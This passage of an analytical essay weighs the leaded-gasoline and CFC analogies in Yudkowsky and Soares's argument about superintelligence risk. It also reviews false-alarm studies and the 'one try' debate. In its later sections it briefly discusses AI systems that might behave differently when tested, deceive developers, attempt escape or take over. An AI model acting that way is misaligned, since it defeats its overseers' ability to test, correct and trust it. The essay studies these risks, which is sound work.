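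Barnett and colleagues argue that if progress is gradual, developers can fix problems as they appear. They say this is how cars and planes became safer, and how OpenAI made its models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. With leaded gasoline, trial and correction worked inside the Dayton plant, by Kehoe's account, but failed on the streets for half a century because the harm was slow and no doctor could trace a particular child's difficulties to exhaust. So repeated correction works on harms that people notice and can connect to a cause. But the lead story doesn't support the book's claim that humanity gets only one try with AI, because most people survived leaded gasoline and governments eventually got rid of it.

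The complaint about fiction applies to the parables about aliens and alchemists, but not to Midgley, who was a real person. The semi-outsider reviewer finished the book unpersuaded but still defends the parables. He thinks their critics have mistaken the intended audience, since the book is for lay readers and links to more technical arguments online.

A true story can still persuade people more than it should. Barnett made this complaint before the book came out, in *Against most AI risk analogies*. He accepts that analogies help to explain ideas, but says people constantly mistake them for arguments. *Analogy bank for AI safety* suggests that a single example, such as cigarettes, may be enough to answer someone who doubts that a technology could do more harm than good. Leaded gasoline would work just as well. Similarly, Midgley's case shows that a confident builder can be badly wrong, but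 not that today's AI developers are.

AI Policy Takes' *But AI is different* criticizes a double standard in the wider debate. When someone cites a reassuring precedent, such as humanity's long record of controlling other people, the pessimists answer that AI is different. But if AI is too different for reassuring history to count, alarming history would seem not to count either. The Midgley comparison mostly avoids this objection because it concerns the people who build a technology. The executives and engineers working on a superintelligence are human, however strange it might be, and they have the usual difficulty believing bad news about their own work. The objection is a serious problem only if someone uses lead to predict what the AI itself would do.

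### Mustard gas, dynamite and leaded gasoline

Miller compared AI to leaded gasoline in Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.* (2024). The essay was published the year before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so it is not a reply to them, but it suggests that they should have compared AI to a different chemical.

Miller compares leaded gasoline to AI that does a useful job but causes unintended harm. One example is Amazon's system for screening job applications, which learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked women down. Another is an AI companion that draws lonely people further into isolation. Miller recommends listening to critics before such systems become widespread.

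Miller uses dynamite to represent AI that is equally good for building and for attacking. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 for demolition and tunneling, and three years later the Prussian army was using it against French fortifications. The French had no dynamite of their own because their government was still processing the license. Miller concludes that defensive AI tools should be widely available.

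Miller puts two kinds of AI in the same group as mustard gas, AI designed as a weapon and self-improving AI that could cause extinction because it surpasses humans without learning to value human life. Miller thinks it best never to release such AI, or even to make it, and wants governments, especially those of the United States and China, to start preparing an agreement now. The precedent is a 1925 treaty. It is an imperfect precedent because the treaty banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their manufacture, and it came eight years after mustard gas reached the Western Front, when armies had already seen what the gas did.

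By this classification, Yudkowsky and Soares use a leaded gasoline story to illustrate a mustard gas danger. Lead is a poor guide to how bad the outcome would be, since it harmed millions of people but left a society able to ban it. But lead fits their argument better than mustard gas does in two other respects. First, the people making mustard gas for the front knew it was harmful, whereas AI companies expect their product to do a great deal of good. Miller says the lead disaster happened because its developers, with a lucrative market in view, "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," and the book uses Midgley to make almost exactly the same point. Second, the book predicts that AI will kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else, rather than out of malice, much as lead poisoning was a side effect of making engines run more smoothly.

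Miller's later review of the book does not mention Midgley. It breaks the book's argument into five steps that must all hold: AIs develop preferences, the preferences conflict with human values, the AIs try to eliminate humanity, they succeed, and nobody gets to learn from mistakes. Miller thinks the first step is the weak one. The book's example is a self-driving taxi that supposedly has to want to arrive in order to find its way around any city. Miller answers that a navigation system routes around a closed road, and a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces that output from that input.

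Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe behavior, not feelings, so they say a chess program wants to win. This answers only part of the objection, because Miller also asks why an AI would have lasting goals that it protects from change, and a chess program does nothing to stop anyone switching it off. cipher, who had the same doubt, found a better answer after finishing the book. AI may not inevitably develop goals, but companies are deliberately building agents that act and make choices on people's behalf.

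The grading experiment partly changed Miller's mind. In the preface, Miller concedes that the models seem to be guided by anticipated consequences, which is "not yet a goal, but it's a gesture toward one." Miller did not withdraw the rest of the review.

### What lead and CFCs each call for

The book pairs leaded gasoline with CFCs, but GM went ahead with leaded gasoline despite warnings, whereas it had no warnings about CFCs. Precautions that would have helped with one would have done little about the other.

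The country needed someone outside the industry who could block leaded gasoline. The Surgeon General lacked that power, and the companies had some control over the government's tests. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, industry-funded scientists then took charge of the criteria for judging lead's health effects. Independent testing, a requirement that sellers prove safety, and a fair trial of alcohol blends would have addressed failings that people could see at the time.

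None of this would have stopped Freon, because an independent laboratory in 1930 would have run much the same toxicity tests and got the same answer. Protecting against a hazard that nobody has imagined takes different measures. Regulators could have limited early production, arranged for someone to measure where the gas ended up, and made sure that a substitute was available. Even without knowing about ozone, a chemist could have asked what happens to a gas that nothing near the ground breaks down. An outright ban would also have harmed people, since the refrigerants that Freon replaced could kill people in their homes.

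The AI equivalents of the measures that suited lead are outside audits and a legal power to block a release, while the equivalent for CFCs is gradual release with close monitoring. Gradual release is useful only if the harm comes slowly enough to notice and reverse, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that harm from superintelligence would.

In chapter 12, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger from AI is foreseeable and that developers are pressing on regardless. Their argument depends on the lead story, because nothing in the invention of CFCs resembles that situation. The comparison is therefore only as strong as the evidence for their warning. Hamilton had centuries of medical evidence that lead poisons people, while Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory that many specialists dispute.

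CFCs fit a different argument in the book, that safety tests on weak AIs may not carry over to strong ones. Kraus quotes the supplement's claim that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one able to kill everyone. Something similar happened with Freon, which passed honest tests at ground level but damaged the ozone layer high in the atmosphere. However, ozone loss was slow enough for scientists to find the cause and for governments to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to have that time with superintelligence.

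## What the history of lead and CFCs says about heeding warnings

### How often warnings prove right

The Guardian's review answers the book's examples of ignored danger with failed predictions of doom, from Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population tends to outgrow the food supply to Y2K, the fear that computers would break down when the year 2000 began. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) made this objection before the book came out. It likens Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* and predicted that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." That did not happen, largely because new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than the population grew.

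A weakness of the Midgley story is that people remember him because Hamilton and Henderson turned out to be right. If lead in exhaust had proved harmless, nobody would open a chapter with him. This is selection bias, and cases picked for their outcome can't show how often such warnings prove right. A list of failed prophets has the same defect, since people put Malthus and Ehrlich on it because they were wrong.

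Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong, but nobody would have survived to record a correct one, so these failures are weaker evidence against new predictions than they look. Ehrlich's failed prediction of famine is more informative, because plenty of people would have survived the famine to confirm it.

A fair test would start with a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Nobody has such a list, but Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), examines the cases that critics of regulation cite most. The editors of an earlier volume had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and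 "health scares," interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged false alarms.

They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases, or about 5 percent, qualified. In roughly a third of the cases the risk was real. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for instance, but a US federal program found that it damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. In another third, including mobile phones, they considered the evidence unsettled. The rest included alarms that no regulator acted on and cases where removing one danger would have created another.

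Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures can't support that conclusion for warnings in general. The 5 percent is the share of complaints about overreaction that met a strict standard, not the share of warnings that proved false. Their definition also leaves out false warnings that governments rejected. Large studies found no link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella, but that scare doesn't count because no authority stopped the vaccinations. The study does show that many popular examples of needless regulation are bad examples.

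The result is even harder to apply to AI. Toxicologists could keep testing saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats, until they understood why it did not do the same in people. But if governments ban superintelligence and nobody builds it, nobody will find out whether the warning was right. Most of the false alarms also did fairly little harm. American regulators were slow to approve the irradiation of food, but consumers lost little because manufacturers had other ways to keep food clean. People could lose far more from a needless ban on superintelligence, though less capable AI might still provide some of the benefits.

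Swine flu was the most harmful of the four false alarms. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the program in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the flu epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

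One of the government's advisers had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. By some accounts, officials rejected this because distribution would take too long. The AI employees who asked Washington in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown proposed a similar compromise. It has the same weakness, because it works only if the government still has enough time to act once a clear sign appears.

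Y2K is harder to classify as a failed prediction, because successful repairs and a needless panic would both have led to a quiet New Year's Day. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and could miscalculate ages, interest or schedules. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the new year brought only scattered faults. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had little trouble, which suggests that others spent more than they needed to. But those countries also benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. The flaw was real, since engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail. There was much less evidence for forecasts of social collapse.

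Given this mixed record, the blog Bayesian Investor sensibly suggests starting with a strong presumption that apocalyptic warnings are hype, but remaining willing to abandon it. The blogger admits to having become complacent after a century of pandemics that did less harm in the United States than alarmists expected. News reports had also exaggerated so many ordinary storms that people found it hard to believe accurate forecasts of Hurricane Katrina. After many poor warnings, it is reasonable to demand good evidence for the next one, as long as that evidence is not ignored.

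### Lead after 1926

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* examines when each hazard it covers drew its first credible scientific warning and when the authorities acted. For lead in gasoline, that warning came in 1922, a year before the first sale. By the mid-1930s, at least 70 percent of American gasoline contained lead, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

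For decades the industry's defense relied on a mistake about how much lead people naturally carry. Kehoe found lead in Dayton workers who did not handle TEL, and later in farmers from a remote village outside Mexico City. He concluded that everyone naturally has some lead in their body and that such amounts are harmless. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the error while measuring lead in rocks to determine the age of the Earth. Lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples, so he set out to find its source. Greenland's ice builds up in datable layers, which let him trace how lead in the air had risen over time.

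In 1965, 42 years after leaded gasoline went on sale, Patterson published a paper arguing that typical lead levels in people were not natural. He and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe's farmers were a poor comparison group because they carried industrial lead too. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

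Patterson had shown that people carried far too much lead, but not how it affected children. Herbert Needleman, a physician, studied this with federal money that became available in the 1970s. Blood tests mostly reflect recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so he collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children and compared the lead in the teeth with the children's intelligence and behavior. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead had IQs about 5 points lower on average.

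The industry called that difference small. But IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the whole curve moves down by 5 points, the share of children below 70 rises from about 2.3 to 4.8 percent, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1.0 percent. A study like Needleman's can't exclude every other cause, since children exposed to more lead may also be poorer. A later analysis that pooled seven studies found a similar loss, about 6 points as blood lead rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per deciliter.

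The phase-out had begun before Needleman published. In 1970 GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl eight years earlier, announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet the limits in the Clean Air Act. Converters use platinum to clean the exhaust, and lead ruins the platinum. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate rule to protect health, in case someone found a replacement for platinum and lead came back. The agency issued one in 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1976. The EPA estimated that removing lead would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, but the figure in an industry advertisement was a million.

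Germany set its own lead limits in the 1970s. In the 1980s it pressed for lead-free fuel across Europe because it wanted catalytic converters to protect its dying forests. Medical evidence mattered in both countries, but the damage lead does to catalytic converters was another strong reason to remove it.

Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American gasoline fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from January 1, 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

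### CFCs after 1974

The first warning about CFCs came in June 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in the journal *Nature*. They worked out how the chlorine that ultraviolet light frees from CFCs would destroy ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms. The reaction has two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen. A loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine, which can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. This is why a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can thin the ozone layer.

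Manufacturers replied that the theory was unproven. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and cleaning kept growing. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Scientists had expected a slow thinning of a few percent. Their models did not include the ice clouds that form over Antarctica in winter, where chemical reactions turn chlorine from harmless forms into destructive ones.

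Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The treaty required countries only to halve production by the late 1990s, but later agreements banned it. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Rich countries ended production, apart from a few exempted uses, on the same day that the American ban on leaded road fuel took effect.

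| | Leaded gasoline | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1923 | 1930 |
| First scientific warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| First US restriction | 1973 | 1978 |
| Ended in the United States | 1996 (road fuel) | 1996 (most production) |
| Ended worldwide | 2021 (road fuel) | 2010 (most production) |
| Warning to first US restriction | 51 years | 4 years |
| Warning to end in the United States | 74 years | 22 years |
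| Warning to end worldwide | 99 years | 36 years |

The two products lasted about equally long in the United States, 73 years for leaded gasoline and 66 for CFCs, but for different reasons. Leaded gasoline remained in use for decades after scientists had warned against it. With CFCs, two thirds of the time passed before anyone knew they were dangerous.

The damage outlasts the bans. Old lead remains in soil and dust. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries keep to the agreement, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

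### Whether there would be a second try

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence in Midgley's story that the world can give up a profitable technology. Rival governments agreed to limit CFCs during the Cold War, and the limits worked. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty against superintelligence, can fairly cite it. But chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, whereas no product offers everything that AI companies hope to get from superintelligence. The protocol also began with modest cuts and grew stricter as evidence came in, while a treaty against superintelligence would have to be strict before anyone had seen the harm.

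The book's claim that humanity gets only one try matters here. Yudkowsky (2026) defends it most fully in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that any method for surviving an AI able to kill everyone has to come from experiments on AIs that can't, and that if the method then fails, nobody will be left to correct it. He does not claim that a superintelligence would win instantly or that developers can learn nothing from weaker systems.

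One of his examples is Mars Observer, a NASA spacecraft that cost $813 million. Engineers had tested it on Earth, understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes. They lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and then exploded. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. With AI, he adds, the system being tested may notice the difference and behave differently, just as someone who is honest with ten dollars may not be with a billion.

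The claim assumes that a bad enough failure would kill everyone, and that lessons from weaker AIs will not carry over reliably to AIs capable of causing such a failure. Critics mostly dispute the second assumption. Commenters on *Irretrievability* collected replies to Yudkowsky's earlier statements of the argument. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a great deal from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher, thinks AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers chances to improve their methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that developers might learn from catching AIs that attempt to take over.

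Another commenter observed that the disagreement is about how much carries over, and that Yudkowsky's historical examples can't determine how much does. The examples also don't show that a single try usually fails. As a further comment points out, Germany had one try at invading France in 1940 and succeeded. Y2K had a fixed deadline too, but engineers could reproduce the conditions of January 1, 2000 in advance by changing a clock, and nobody has an equally faithful test for superintelligence.

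The ozone hole partly supports both sides. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical reaction, but they and their colleagues did not foresee the hole, because conditions over Antarctica differed from those in their models. Yudkowsky fears this kind of error, but this one was survivable, and researchers found its cause within a few years. Some of this was luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had based its refrigerants on bromine, he said, the world could have faced a catastrophic ozone hole in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew what was happening.

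A commenter with an interest in control theory usefully frames the dispute by saying that a system is lost when it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. The corrections to lead and CFCs took decades, and they worked because the harm accumulated slowly. Gradual progress in AI would therefore not be enough unless it were also slow compared with the response of companies and governments. Companies can withdraw a faulty model much faster than anyone can remove lead from soil, but only while they still control the model. PreventionWeb, summarizing the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, notes that new technologies spread faster than they used to, which leaves less time to recognize a danger.

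Critics who expect AI failures to be correctable must also assume that the failures will be noticeable. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will do anything unmistakably alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous. They expect people to get used to each slightly more competent escape attempt. Another page, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, argues that warning signs are useless to people who don't know what to do about them. Its example is Stockton Rush, whose company took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible it had designed. The vessel imploded in 2023 with Rush aboard.

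The deaths at Bayway were a clear warning, and they stopped sales for a time. But the officials who investigated relied on a short study and left further research to the industry, so leaded gasoline returned. The ozone hole led to a treaty in little more than two years. By then governments had a thirteen-year-old explanation of how CFCs destroy ozone, measurements from scientists who did not work for the manufacturers, and an obvious remedy, which was to stop making CFCs. AI developers could also stop using a model they found to be dangerous, but they would need to know why it had become dangerous before they could safely build a more capable one.
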